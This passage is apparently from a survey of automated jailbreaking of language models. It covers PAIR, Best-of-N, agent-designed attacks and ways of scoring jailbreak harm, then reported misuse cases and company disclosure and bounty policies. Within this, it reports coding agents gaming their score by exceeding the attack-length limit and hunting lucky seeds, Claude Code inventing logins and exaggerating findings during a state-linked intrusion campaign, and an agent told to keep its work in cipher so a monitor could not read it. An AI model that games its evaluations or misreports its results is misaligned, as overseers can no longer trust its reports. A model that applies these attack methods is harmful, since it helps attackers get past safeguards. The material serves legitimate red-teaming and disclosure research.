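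### A second model that rewrites the prompt

PAIR, described in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* by Chao and colleagues, can find a jailbreak in about twenty queries and needs no gradients. One model writes a jailbreak prompt, the target replies, and the first model uses the reply to write a better version. The target receives only the latest version. The prompts are in ordinary language, so a perplexity filter is much less effective against them.

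Researchers who had one model devise strategies for jailbreaking others told Scientific American that this could make the work 25 times faster. The attacking model can be small. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* describes work by Li and colleagues in which specially trained attackers with only a billion parameters jailbroke far bigger models. But plain PAIR, like the gibberish strings, works poorly on newer models, and it almost never succeeded against those Claude and GPT models.

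### Random variation

Best-of-N is much cruder. A program makes random changes to a harmful request, such as scrambled letters and odd capitals, and resends it until one version gets a harmful answer. The program doesn't use failed attempts to choose the next changes.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price, Lynch and colleagues) tested this on 159 HarmBench requests. With up to 10,000 attempts per request, the success rate was 89% on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A single unaltered attempt on Claude succeeded 0.6% of the time. The researchers checked every apparent success by hand, but they counted answers that gave only part of the harmful information as successes.

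A hundred attempts per request were enough to jailbreak Claude on 41% of requests and GPT-4o on 50%. The GPT-4o attempts cost $9, presumably for the whole set of requests. If $9 covered only one request, each attempt would have cost nine cents, which is a lot for a short query.

The attack success rate (ASR) rises with the number of attempts (N) according to the power law from the first section, −log(ASR) = a·N^(−b). A curve through the two Claude results has b ≈ 0.28, so each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves −log(ASR). It predicts a success rate of about 62% after 1,000 attempts and 88% after 100,000. Hughes and colleagues fitted the law to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the final success rate with an average error of 4.6 percentage points across text, images and audio.

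The law is not exact, and *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found that Llama 3 8B doesn't follow it. Marco Biroli argues in *Escaping Alignment* that b changes as attempts add up, because requests vary in difficulty in a way that no fixed power law matches. In his model the attacker's failure rate falls faster and faster, so a forecast from a few attempts would underestimate the success rate of an attacker who makes many. The original forecasts were too low for the models that attacks ended up succeeding against most often. But Biroli tested only models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and he mostly added noise to the model's internal representation of the text instead of changing the letters.

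Best-of-N seems to exploit randomness rather than a particular weakness. Text prompts that had worked once worked only about 30% of the time when Hughes and colleagues sent them again, and no pattern distinguished the successful changes from the others. Resending a request unchanged was much less effective than varying it. The method also combines well with others. Adding a many-shot prompt in front reduced the attempts needed for a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from about 6,000 to 274.

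### Agents that write the attack algorithm

In all of these methods, a person designed the search. In 2026, researchers began to give that job to coding agents too. They used a loop that Andrej Karpathy had published for improving model-training code, in which a coding agent edits a program, runs it, looks at the score and decides what to try next.

*Claudini* applies this loop to gradient-guided search. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 code for 33 existing attack methods, their past results and a scoring script with a fixed computing budget. The agent had to write a better search algorithm, not the attack strings.

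Its first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that judges whether messages are safe. The agent worked with a single harmful request in two runs of 100 rounds each. The researchers then tested the resulting algorithms on 40 other requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best algorithm from one run got 80% of them past the safeguard, and the best from the other got 75% past. The strongest existing method had a success rate of 47.5%. These figures count harmful requests that the safeguard labelled as safe, so an attacker would still have to get the model behind it to answer.

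The second test was for prompt injection. The agent developed its algorithms on the task of making three small, unrelated models output random tokens. The researchers then used the algorithms to try to make Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model specially trained to resist prompt injection, output a single word instead of doing its task. The best algorithm succeeded in all 50 trials, compared with 82% for the best older method after automatic tuning. That is impressive because the agent had never worked on this model or task.

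The agents depended heavily on the library of earlier methods. Opus 4.6 reduced the loss on one small model to 0.12 when it had all 33 methods, but only to 2.12 when it had just GCG and an internet connection. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 1.06 and 6.03. Most of the progress came from combining published ideas and adjusting their settings, and the few new ideas were mainly ways to get a stalled search moving again. The researchers suspect their set-up held the agents back, because it counted each complete attack run as one step and left little room for small experiments.

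Automatic tuning alone reduced the loss of the strongest older method from 3.78 to 1.70, so a new attack that beats an untuned baseline in an academic paper may not be much of an advance.

Some of the agents cheated. After about 95 rounds in one run, Claude began lengthening the attack string beyond the limit and searching for random seeds that happened to score well, which improved its score but didn't help on unseen requests. GPT-5.5 found a way to meet the target without improving the algorithm. In another run, it found a Claude agent working on the same computers and tried to build on the Claude agent's solutions.

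In *AutoRISE* (2026), a coding agent edits the entire program that generates jailbreaks, not just the search procedure, and the system keeps or reverses each edit according to a score from three judge models. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) criticises systems that only record which attacks worked. Its system stores testable explanations of why attacks worked, so that it can apply lessons from one target to the next.

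How agents compare with people depends on the task. The best models solved up to 61% of the 70 attack challenges in AIRTBench. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) reports that these models were more than 5,000 times as efficient as human operators on the difficult challenges.

### Reasoning models as attackers

Hagendorff and colleagues used a much simpler set-up. They gave a reasoning model a system prompt containing a harmful goal and some advice on persuasion, then left it to talk to another model for ten turns. Four reasoning models attacked nine target models with 70 harmful requests.

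The headline success rate of 97.14% means that, for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced an answer with the highest harm score. It is not the percentage of conversations that succeeded.

Among the attacking models, DeepSeek-R1 got a top-scoring answer from at least one target on 90% of requests and Grok 3 Mini on 87%. Qwen3 235B did so on only 13%, largely because it kept revealing its plan to the target. Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave at least one such answer on 90% of requests, GPT-4o on 61% and Claude 4 Sonnet on 3% (two of 70).

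Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability is essential for an attacker, but their evidence is weak because it comes from one model that doesn't reason before it answers. That model, DeepSeek-V3, did badly as an attacker, with four top-scoring answers out of 900. But its average harm score of 0.89 was higher than the 0.55 of Qwen3 235B, which does reason, so reasoning is clearly not enough to make a model a good attacker.

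The attackers invented little, since most of their tactics were already in the system prompt. They used flattery in 85% of cases and an educational or research excuse in 69%. The method changes who can carry out a long, persuasive attack. It also seems fairly easy to weaken. When the researchers added a fixed safety reminder to every message, only five of DeepSeek-R1's 900 messages got a top-scoring answer, on a sample of ten requests. They didn't measure how the reminder affected ordinary use.

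### What the search costs, and what a ban prevents

| Method | Access it needs | Reported cost | Exposure to account bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert working by hand | Chat | 10 minutes to over seven hours per model (Davies) | Depends on how many messages trigger a flag |
| Gradient-guided search | Open weights | 3 × 10^17 arithmetic operations per attack on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, 10^18 on Meta-SecAlign-70B (*Claudini*) | None until the attacker tries the result on a product |
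| PAIR | Chat | About 20 queries | Low to moderate |
| Reasoning model | Chat | 10 messages per conversation (Hagendorff and colleagues) | Low to moderate |
| Best-of-N | API | $9 with 100 attempts per request on GPT-4o | High |
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | API | $210–330 and 660,000–800,000 queries (UK AISI) | Very high |

Gradient search takes little compute. A chip that sustains 3 × 10^14 operations a second would finish an attack on the OpenAI safeguard in about 17 minutes and one on Meta-SecAlign-70B in about 56 minutes. The search runs on the attacker's own computers, so providers cannot see or stop it, but the resulting attack may not work on other models.

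Boundary Point Jailbreaking defeated Anthropic's first-generation classifiers, which had largely withstood thousands of hours of human attempts, as well as the input classifier OpenAI used for GPT-5. The queries cost only a few hundred dollars. But UK AISI ran the attack on accounts the companies had exempted from bans, and it says repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned. If a provider banned an account after 100 flagged messages, and half of the queries drew a flag, 660,000 queries would get 3,300 accounts banned.

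PAIR and the reasoning models look better suited to attacking a product that bans accounts, since they need only a few messages, which read like ordinary conversation. This is an inference from the number of queries, as the published success rates don't show how long an account would last before being banned. Money is also a poor measure of difficulty for the most advanced attacks. Boundary Point Jailbreaking took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help.

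## How much harm can a jailbreak do?

A jailbreak that gets past a refusal doesn't necessarily give the attacker anything useful. The answer may be vague, wrong, or no better than the results of a web search. Many of the successes reported in early papers were of this kind.

### Answers that only look harmful

In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 43% of the time. The original paper had printed the start of an answer that seemed to give bomb-making instructions. When Souly and colleagues ran the attack and read the full answers, they found nothing an attacker could act on.

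They blamed the scoring. Many papers counted any answer that didn't explicitly refuse. In StrongREJECT, their replacement, an AI judge decides whether the model refused, then rates how specific and how convincing the answer is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 or 0, and the judge's two 1-to-5 ratings are rescaled from 0 to 1. An answer rated 3 for specificity and 4 for convincingness scores (0.5 + 0.75)/2, or about 0.63. Incoherent rambling scores zero, the same as a refusal.

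To test this, the researchers had people rate 1,361 answers. Searching for refusal phrases overstated the harmfulness of an answer by an average of 0.48 on the 0-to-1 scale, while StrongREJECT overstated it by 0.01. The phrase search also tended to rank jailbreak methods higher when people found them less effective.

Souly and colleagues then tried 37 jailbreaks on 313 requests. Only two methods averaged more than 0.5 on GPT-4o. But choosing the best method for each request raised the average to 0.95, so an attacker willing to try every method could still get nearly everything they asked for.

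*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports that StrongREJECT is still among the strongest automated judges.

### The jailbreak tax

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) used questions with known answers in *The Jailbreak Tax* because a wrong answer can be specific and convincing. They used a system prompt or extra training to make models refuse ordinary maths and biology questions, then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. In another version, they reworded school maths problems to be about subjects such as bombs, which made Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse 93% of them. They also reworded the problems to be about unicorns and potions, to check that the strange wording hadn't made them harder.

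The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's accuracy that the attack destroys:

tax = (accuracy before − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy before

The tax counts only questions the jailbroken model answers, so it measures the quality of the help, not how often the attack works. Llama 3.1 70B normally got 94% of the school maths problems right. PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt, imposed a tax of up to 91%, which would leave about 8% right. Many-shot jailbreaking reduced the model's accuracy very little, but it got past the refusals less than 20% of the time on the biology questions. Across all eight attacks, there was no clear relationship between the success rate and the tax.

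PAIR was also one of the most effective methods in the StrongREJECT tests, which seems to contradict this. That's probably because changing one number while rewriting a maths problem can make it a different problem, whereas an open question can keep its meaning when loosely paraphrased. StrongREJECT's judge also doesn't check answers against a known solution.

Nikolić and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduced accuracy about as much in bigger models as in smaller ones. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that among newer models, the more capable ones lost less. The Anthropic team tested 28 jailbreaks on five of the company's models, using five sets of harmless biology and science questions. The average loss was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. The table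 shows accuracy on three of the five tests.

| Model | Biology recall: normal | Jailbroken | Graduate-level science: normal | Jailbroken | DNA cloning: normal | Jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 82.2% | 55.1% | 64.6% | 39.1% | 57.6% | 39.7% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 77.8% | 74.2% | 56.6% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 82.4% | 83.3% | 68.5% | 75.8% | 62.7% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning | 89.9% | 87.8% | 92.4% | 87.3% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

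Most of the remaining loss on Opus 4.6 comes from the cloning test. The average loss on the other four tests is about 3.5%. Even when jailbroken, the model beat an unhindered Sonnet 4.5 on all five tests.

The two studies may disagree because they used different attacks. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks in the 2026 study hide the question in a cipher, which preserves all its information for a model that can decode it. Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. If a rewriting attack like PAIR loses some of the question's information, a more capable target can't recover it.

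However, Anthropic's production classifiers block most of the 28 jailbreaks. Complex ciphers that did evade the classifiers reduced the model's accuracy by roughly a third. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, UK AISI's automated attack, is the exception. It evaded the classifier on 92–100% of 25 harmful biology requests and reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 by just 2%.

Jailbreaks may be less useful for longer tasks. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training worked as a research agent on biology tasks under nine of the jailbreaks. Its score fell by an average of 40%, from its normal 58.6%. The researchers had told the agent to keep its work in cipher so that a monitor couldn't read it, but it often slipped back into plain text. A better-designed attack might lower the score less.

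The main results are also limited to one company's models, and they assume that harmless questions are a fair substitute for harmful ones. For each jailbreak and test, Zhu and colleagues report the best result from ten ways of asking, but an attacker who can't recognise a correct answer may not know which way is best. Even so, they sensibly advise that a company arguing that its model is safe should not count on jailbreaks making the model less capable.

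### What makes one jailbreak worse than another

A jailbreak's severity depends on how consistently it works across questions, as well as on the quality of the answers, because a serious project requires many answers. If a project needs ten, and a method works on each independently 50% of the time, the chance of getting all ten in one pass is about 0.1%. With a method that works 95% of the time, the chance is about 60%.

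The harm also depends on how much the answers add to what search engines and other existing tools provide, which researchers call uplift. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before then would have been severe. The same jailbreak today would give an attacker nothing, since every security scanner detects the flaw.

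How many people can use a jailbreak depends on how much skill it takes and how secret it is. *Security Stress Test* (2026), by the safety organisation FAR.AI, reports that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98–100% of the time. A jailbreak published for the previous model worked without changes.

The harm also depends on whether the method works on the live product, with its classifiers and account bans. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost to an attacker of reliably jailbreaking a model for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Of the four models tested, only Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were jailbroken, at an estimated cost of less than $300 each.

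Until 2026 there was no agreed scale for combining these factors. That summer, Anthropic published a draft called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which covers only cybersecurity and runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale is modeled on CVSS, the standard scoring system for software flaws.

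CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from a Washington think tank, proposes similar criteria for the US government.

| Question | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How many kinds of request does it cover? | Breadth of capability gain | Universality |
| What does it add to existing tools? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How much skill and effort does an attack take? | Ease of weaponisation | Partly covered by diffusion |
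| How many people can obtain it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| Does it work in long conversations and on agents? | No separate axis | Depth |
| Does it get past every layer of the live product? | No separate axis | No separate axis |

Anthropic's draft adds up the scores on its four axes. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum rating. Reviewers can raise the rating, for example if the flaw will take a long time to fix, but they can't lower it below that minimum.

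Because the rating adds the scores together, a well-known, easy jailbreak that helps only novices could outrank a secret one that helps experts a great deal, unless the reviewers intervene. The rating can also rise without any change to the jailbreak itself. A method can score zero for discoverability while a trusted researcher keeps it confidential, and full marks once someone posts it online.

The draft's capability axis compares a jailbroken model with what is already available, including other companies' models, so a weakly protected competitor makes every other company's jailbreaks look less severe. The comparison is reasonable despite this problem, because blocking one model achieves little if another will do the same job.

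In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own CVSS-style scale. It rates capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). A shared scale could at least make disagreements about severity more specific. Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies dispute the severity of what researchers report to them. In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed publicly about how serious a bypass of Fable 5 was.

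### Documented misuse

Few cases of criminals or governments using jailbroken commercial models are well documented, and the accounts usually come from companies with a stake in the subject.

In July 2026, the security company Cato Networks described the activities of a Russian-speaking criminal who calls himself Trim. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trim first posted on a criminal forum on 31 March, with six methods for getting past Claude Opus's safeguards. *Кому Claude, а кому — соучастник* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian account of the same research, gives the date as 13 March. The methods relied on changing the conversation's context and the wording of requests, not on a technical flaw.

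By 21 June, Trim was advertising a product called AI Pentest Checker. It runs 14 ordinary security tools against a website, uses Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue the most serious weaknesses, and has GLM-5, a Chinese model, write up how to exploit them. Trim said he had bought access to Claude from a reseller for $4, that one of his methods worked 90% of the time, and that a scan took less than ten minutes. He also said he had adapted his instructions to Claude from a leaked Fable 5 system prompt.

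Those figures are an advertiser's claims. Another forum user vouched for the methods, but neither user named a victim or a paying customer, and Trim was still offering free access to the first 50 testers. It's also unclear how much the jailbreak contributed, because the 14 scanners work without Claude and Trim himself recommended other models for requests that Claude refused. Although the case is good evidence that criminals build jailbreaks into products, it is weak evidence that those products do much damage.

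The other case involved real intrusions. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The operators told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a security company, and split the operation into tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work. It also said Claude sometimes invented login details or exaggerated what it had found, so the operators had to check its results.

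Anthropic did not name the victims, and outsiders have had little evidence to test its estimate of the model's share of the work. Even if that estimate is too high, a state-linked group found a jailbroken commercial model useful enough to build a campaign around.

### Does public information make a jailbreak harmless?

Some people think most jailbreaks reveal only what anyone could look up. StrongREJECT gives this some support, but only because Souly and colleagues deliberately chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. A high score shows that a model will give out public information, but it is weak evidence about whether the model can help with anything harder. The same is probably true of many jailbreak screenshots on social media.

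The opposing view is that this argument covers only the information a model provides and leaves out the work it can do. The operators in the November 2025 campaign wanted work done, and so did Trim, if his advertisement is accurate. Instructions for scanning a network are public, but carrying them out against 30 organisations takes time and skilled people. An agent that does this work is valuable to an attacker even if it reveals nothing that isn't already public.

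This second view is more convincing for agents and for the strongest models, though the first still fairly describes a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to recite a well-known recipe. The 40% loss in Anthropic's agent test is somewhat reassuring, but it comes from one preliminary experiment in which the attacker had to hide the agent's work from a monitor.

A jailbreak can also become more dangerous without anyone improving it. The old prompt that worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its users access to a newer model's abilities. The 2026 results on the jailbreak tax also suggest that more capable models will lose less of their ability when jailbroken.

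## Who accepts reports of jailbreaks, and on what terms?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google will read a report of an ordinary jailbreak, but none of them pays for one under its general bug bounty. But OpenAI pays up to $50,000 and Anthropic up to $35,000 for universal jailbreaks on biological threats, if the finder signs a non-disclosure agreement.

### Why the usual procedure fits badly

Security researchers normally report software flaws through coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the company privately, the company confirms the flaw and sends users a fix, and the finder then publishes the details. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives 90 days as the usual period of secrecy. The deadline gives the company a reason to fix the flaw quickly. Many flaws also get a number in a public catalogue called CVE, which customers can use to check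 whether they have the fix.

Jailbreak reports are hard to handle at almost every step, beginning with confirmation. If a method works on one attempt in five, a reviewer who tries it five times has a 33% chance (0.8^5) of getting only refusals, and may reject a genuine report.

A similar problem affects chatbot reports that aren't about jailbreaks. In *Cross-Tenant Context Isolation Failure in ChatGPT*, Uzonyi (2026) describes reporting a suspected data leak to OpenAI after ChatGPT showed him what looked like a stranger's medical data. By his account, a reviewer closed the report as "not reproducible". OpenAI later reopened it, found a fault that occurred only in narrow conditions, and paid him $2,000. It did not confirm that the data belonged to a real person.

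When a company confirms a jailbreak, it has no faulty line of code to correct, and outsiders can't inspect what it changes instead. Researchers can compare the old and new versions of an ordinary program, but they can check a model that runs on the company's servers only by sending the prompt again. If the model then refuses, the reason might be a new filter, retraining or chance.

The same jailbreak may also work on several companies' models, so a report to one leaves the others exposed. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) points out that someone who finds a jailbreak in an app built on another company's model may not know which company to tell.

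The CVE catalogue doesn't help much with identifying jailbreaks either. OpenAI (2025) assigns CVE numbers to flaws in its own products, but not to jailbreaks and generally not to flaws on its servers. Two people who report the same jailbreak to different companies therefore have no common label for it.

### What the general bounties exclude

Piao and colleagues read the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws. Of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks, three accepted reports of them. Ten of the 14 that mentioned prompt injection accepted reports of it, as did nine of the ten that mentioned model extraction, in which an attacker copies a company's model. Companies seem readiest to accept reports of flaws that threaten their customers' data or their own property. The survey covers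 policies up to August 2025, and a company that doesn't mention jailbreaks might still accept a report of one.

The companies give several reasons. Google told researchers that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session", and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. Meta excluded some AI issues because researchers can't reproduce them consistently. OpenAI wrote in its 2024 bounty terms that model safety issues are not "discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

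Google's point about the user's own session fairly describes how jailbreaks differ from prompt injection, where the user is the victim. But it is a weak reason to treat jailbreaks as unimportant, because someone who gets help with malware will use it on other people. The objection that nobody can fix jailbreaks one by one is stronger. A bounty works best when each payment removes a flaw, and paying for thousands of variations on a role-play prompt would remove very few.

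The table compares the terms of the three companies.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to report an ordinary jailbreak | Model feedback form | Email | Feedback button in the product |
| Does the general bounty cover it? | No, with rare exceptions | No | No |
| What the company does pay for | Universal jailbreaks on biology, up to $50,000; hijacking of other users' agents; software flaws | Universal jailbreaks on biology, up to $35,000; software flaws | Other AI flaws, up to $20,000 |
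| Confidentiality | Secret until OpenAI agrees to release; non-disclosure agreement for the biology bounty | Secret until Anthropic confirms in writing; non-disclosure agreement for the biology bounty | No attempt to control publication |
| Protection for testers | Safe harbour that included research on model issues in the 2024 terms | Promise not to sue over good-faith research, as judged by Anthropic | Exception for research in the policy on prohibited uses |

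OpenAI's exceptions look hard to qualify for. In March 2026 it opened a Safety Bug Bounty alongside its older security programme. The new programme covers, for example, hidden text that hijacks another user's agent, if the attack works at least half the time. Jailbreaks remain out of scope, and OpenAI (2026) gives the examples of getting a model to be rude or to repeat information that is easy to find with a search engine. It may still reward a flaw that leads directly to user harm and that it can fix with "actionable, discrete remediation steps", but by its own earlier argument, few jailbreaks have a discrete fix.

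OpenAI raised its bounties for software flaws in November 2026, and an exceptional finding can now earn $172,000 with bonuses, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. That is more than three times the top reward for a universal jailbreak on biology.

Anthropic accepts jailbreak reports through several channels. In the May 2026 rules for its main bounty, on the platform HackerOne, Anthropic excludes jailbreaks but invites people to email them with enough detail for the company to reproduce them. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offers a form for universal jailbreaks on biological threats. In July 2026, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5.

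Google started a separate AI bounty in October 2025, by which time it had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products. The bounty excludes jailbreaks and prompt injections, although Google still encourages people to report them, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google's 2023 criteria also excluded harmful answers that were already available online (Google, 2023), which is the same idea as measuring uplift.

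Google is the most relaxed of the three about publication. It writes in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, "We do not try to control which issues are disclosed or how". It sometimes comments on researchers' drafts before they publish.

Piao and colleagues count Microsoft, Meta, Google and Anthropic among nine "active supporters" of AI flaw reporting. Microsoft had revised its AI rules more often than any other company in the survey, and it publishes a table for rating the severity of AI flaws. But the label doesn't mean that a company pays for jailbreaks, since Google has the label and doesn't pay for them.

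### The ChatGPT report that was out of scope

In 2023, a report about ChatGPT fell outside OpenAI's rules for reports. Demeng Chen had found a way to make ChatGPT write about the subjects of a picture when OpenAI's policy restricted it. The report went through the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which buys information about flaws from researchers and passes it to the affected companies.

OpenAI replied that its bug bounty did not cover this type of flaw and that it would forward the report to the appropriate team. The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) treated the reply as a rejection and published the flaw on 13 December 2023 as a zero-day, meaning one that becomes public before there is a known fix. ZDI's *(0Day) OpenAI ChatGPT Improper Input Validation Model Policy Bypass Vulnerability* (2023) gives two dates for the original report, 21 November and 5 December, so OpenAI had either 22 days or eight,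 far fewer than the usual 90.

OpenAI was applying a rule it had already published. TechTarget reported that when the bounty launched in 2023, its terms excluded the content of prompts and responses unless there was a further security impact. The bounty team wouldn't handle or reward a report that was "out of scope", but that didn't mean OpenAI would ignore it. A company that turns such reports away from its bounty gives up some control over when they become public, because the finder has no reward to wait for and no agreed publication date.

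ZDI's advisory also shows that jailbreaks fit poorly into the standard scoring system for software flaws. ZDI gave this one 6.5 out of 10, based on a severe loss of confidentiality and no damage to data or service. But the advisory describes a model writing text that its developer wanted it to withhold. The scoring system has no category for this, and the advisory describes no leak of stored secrets. The only remedy ZDI could suggest was to restrict use of the application.

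### Bounties for universal jailbreaks

The biology bounties avoid the problem of endless small variations by setting one hard test. OpenAI ran its first round in July 2025, on ChatGPT agent. To win, a participant had to start a new chat and use one prompt to get answers to all ten of OpenAI's questions about biological and chemical risks. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) repeated the ten-question format that September.

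OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the number of questions to five but required that the prompt not trigger moderation. It offered $25,000 to the first person to succeed. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the rounds into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward.

Each added question makes the test harder to pass. A prompt that works on each question independently 90% of the time has a 35% chance of working on all ten in one pass, compared with 59% for a set of five. A dangerous method can therefore fail the test, which is presumably why OpenAI may also pay smaller amounts for partial wins.

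Anthropic's top reward has risen from $15,000 in its 2024 round to $25,000 in 2025 and $35,000 now. Under its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, successful applicants get free access to a copy of the latest model with its live classifiers, and a set of harmful biological questions to try. Anthropic alone decides whether a jailbreak qualifies, and it pays on a sliding scale based on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are.

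Outsiders learn little from these bounties. One of Anthropic's earlier bounties produced a universal jailbreak of its first-generation classifiers, but OpenAI's July 2026 announcement gave no results from the company's three earlier rounds. Participants have signed non-disclosure agreements, so they can't supply the missing information. There is good reason for secrecy when a working method might help someone make a biological weapon, but secrecy also means that nobody outside the company can tell whether a bounty went unclaimed because the safeguards were strong or because few skilled people entered.

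Anthropic's secrecy rules could also make it harder to warn other companies. Participants in its biology bounty may not disclose any jailbreak outside the programme without Anthropic's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Read literally, this rule would require a participant to ask Anthropic before warning OpenAI about a method that also works on GPT models, though Anthropic might well agree. In its main bounty, by contrast, the company promises never to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other organisations.

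People who don't want to apply to a private programme can report jailbreaks to a third party such as 0DIN, a bug bounty for generative AI. It pays for jailbreaks, prompt injections and leaks of training data, according to their severity and impact.

### CERT/CC as a go-between

A finder who can't resolve a report with a company, or who needs to reach several companies at once, can go to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, sponsors the center. CERT/CC contacts the affected companies and later publishes a vulnerability note, a public page that describes the flaw, its likely impact and any known solution. It can set a publication date but can't force a company to act.

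CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) describes Time Bandit, a jailbreak that confuses the model about which period of history it is discussing. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and published the note 45 days later, on 30 January 2025. That is its normal deadline and half the usual wait in the industry. Its staff also confirmed the finder's report by reproducing the jailbreak.

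Each note gives every company involved a status of "Affected", "Not Affected" or "Unknown". "Unknown" means only that the company has not given CERT/CC a formal status, so it is not evidence that the flaw remains open. The Time Bandit note, for example, lists OpenAI as "Unknown" and records no formal statement from the company, but it also quotes an OpenAI spokesperson and reports that OpenAI has mitigated the flaw. Counting these labels would therefore be a poor way to find out which companies fix jailbreaks.

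### Protection for testers

Someone who tests a chatbot for jailbreaks usually breaks its terms of service. Longpre and 22 other researchers argued in 2024 that these terms discourage honest testers more than criminals. They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing work in the public interest. Their evidence came mostly from their own experience and informal discussions with colleagues, so it doesn't show how common such suspensions are. They also withheld most details to protect people's identities.

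In the United States, a company could also try to sue people who jailbreak its models under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under the part of copyright law that forbids breaking digital locks. Security researchers have faced legal action under the Act, but it is unclear how far it applies to jailbreaking.

Longpre and colleagues proposed two voluntary commitments, one of which is a legal safe harbour. A company would promise not to sue testers who follow its disclosure rules, such as reporting flaws promptly and respecting other users' privacy. The company could not be the sole judge of whether a tester had acted in good faith. The promise would cover only civil lawsuits, so prosecutors could still bring charges, for example over illegal images that a tester got a model to produce.

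The other commitment, a technical safe harbour, would protect testers' accounts. Universities or other independent bodies could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. Or a company could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension and restore genuine researchers' accounts.

The main reason for caution is that a company can't easily distinguish a researcher from an attacker who claims to be one. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on a tester's conduct, which a court or reviewer could examine afterwards. This argument is convincing for lawsuits but less so for bans, because a company that leaves an account open while it investigates may give a malicious user what they want. Advance approval avoids this problem but lets fewer people in. UK AISI's ban-exempt accounts are already a private arrangement of this kind.

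Companies also worry about the volume of reports. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) describes large technology companies' complaints that poorly researched, AI-written bug reports are making real flaws harder to find. Anthropic may close AI-written reports of false or merely theoretical flaws, and it requires a working demonstration with every submission to its main bounty. The problem would probably be worse for jailbreak reports, because anyone can generate a prompt and an alarming answer in seconds.

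Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after seeing a draft, according to a summary the researchers published with the Knight First Amendment Institute. The AI company Cohere allowed adversarial testing, but without an explicit legal promise. Google's prohibited use policy has an exception that lets journalists, academics and security researchers report flaws through its product feedback buttons.

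Anthropic has moved less on this point. Its May 2026 rules still give it "final and sole discretion" to decide who is acting in good faith, the wording that Longpre and colleagues criticised two years earlier. It is also unclear whether its promise not to sue covers someone who reports a jailbreak by email, since the programme that contains the promise excludes jailbreaks.

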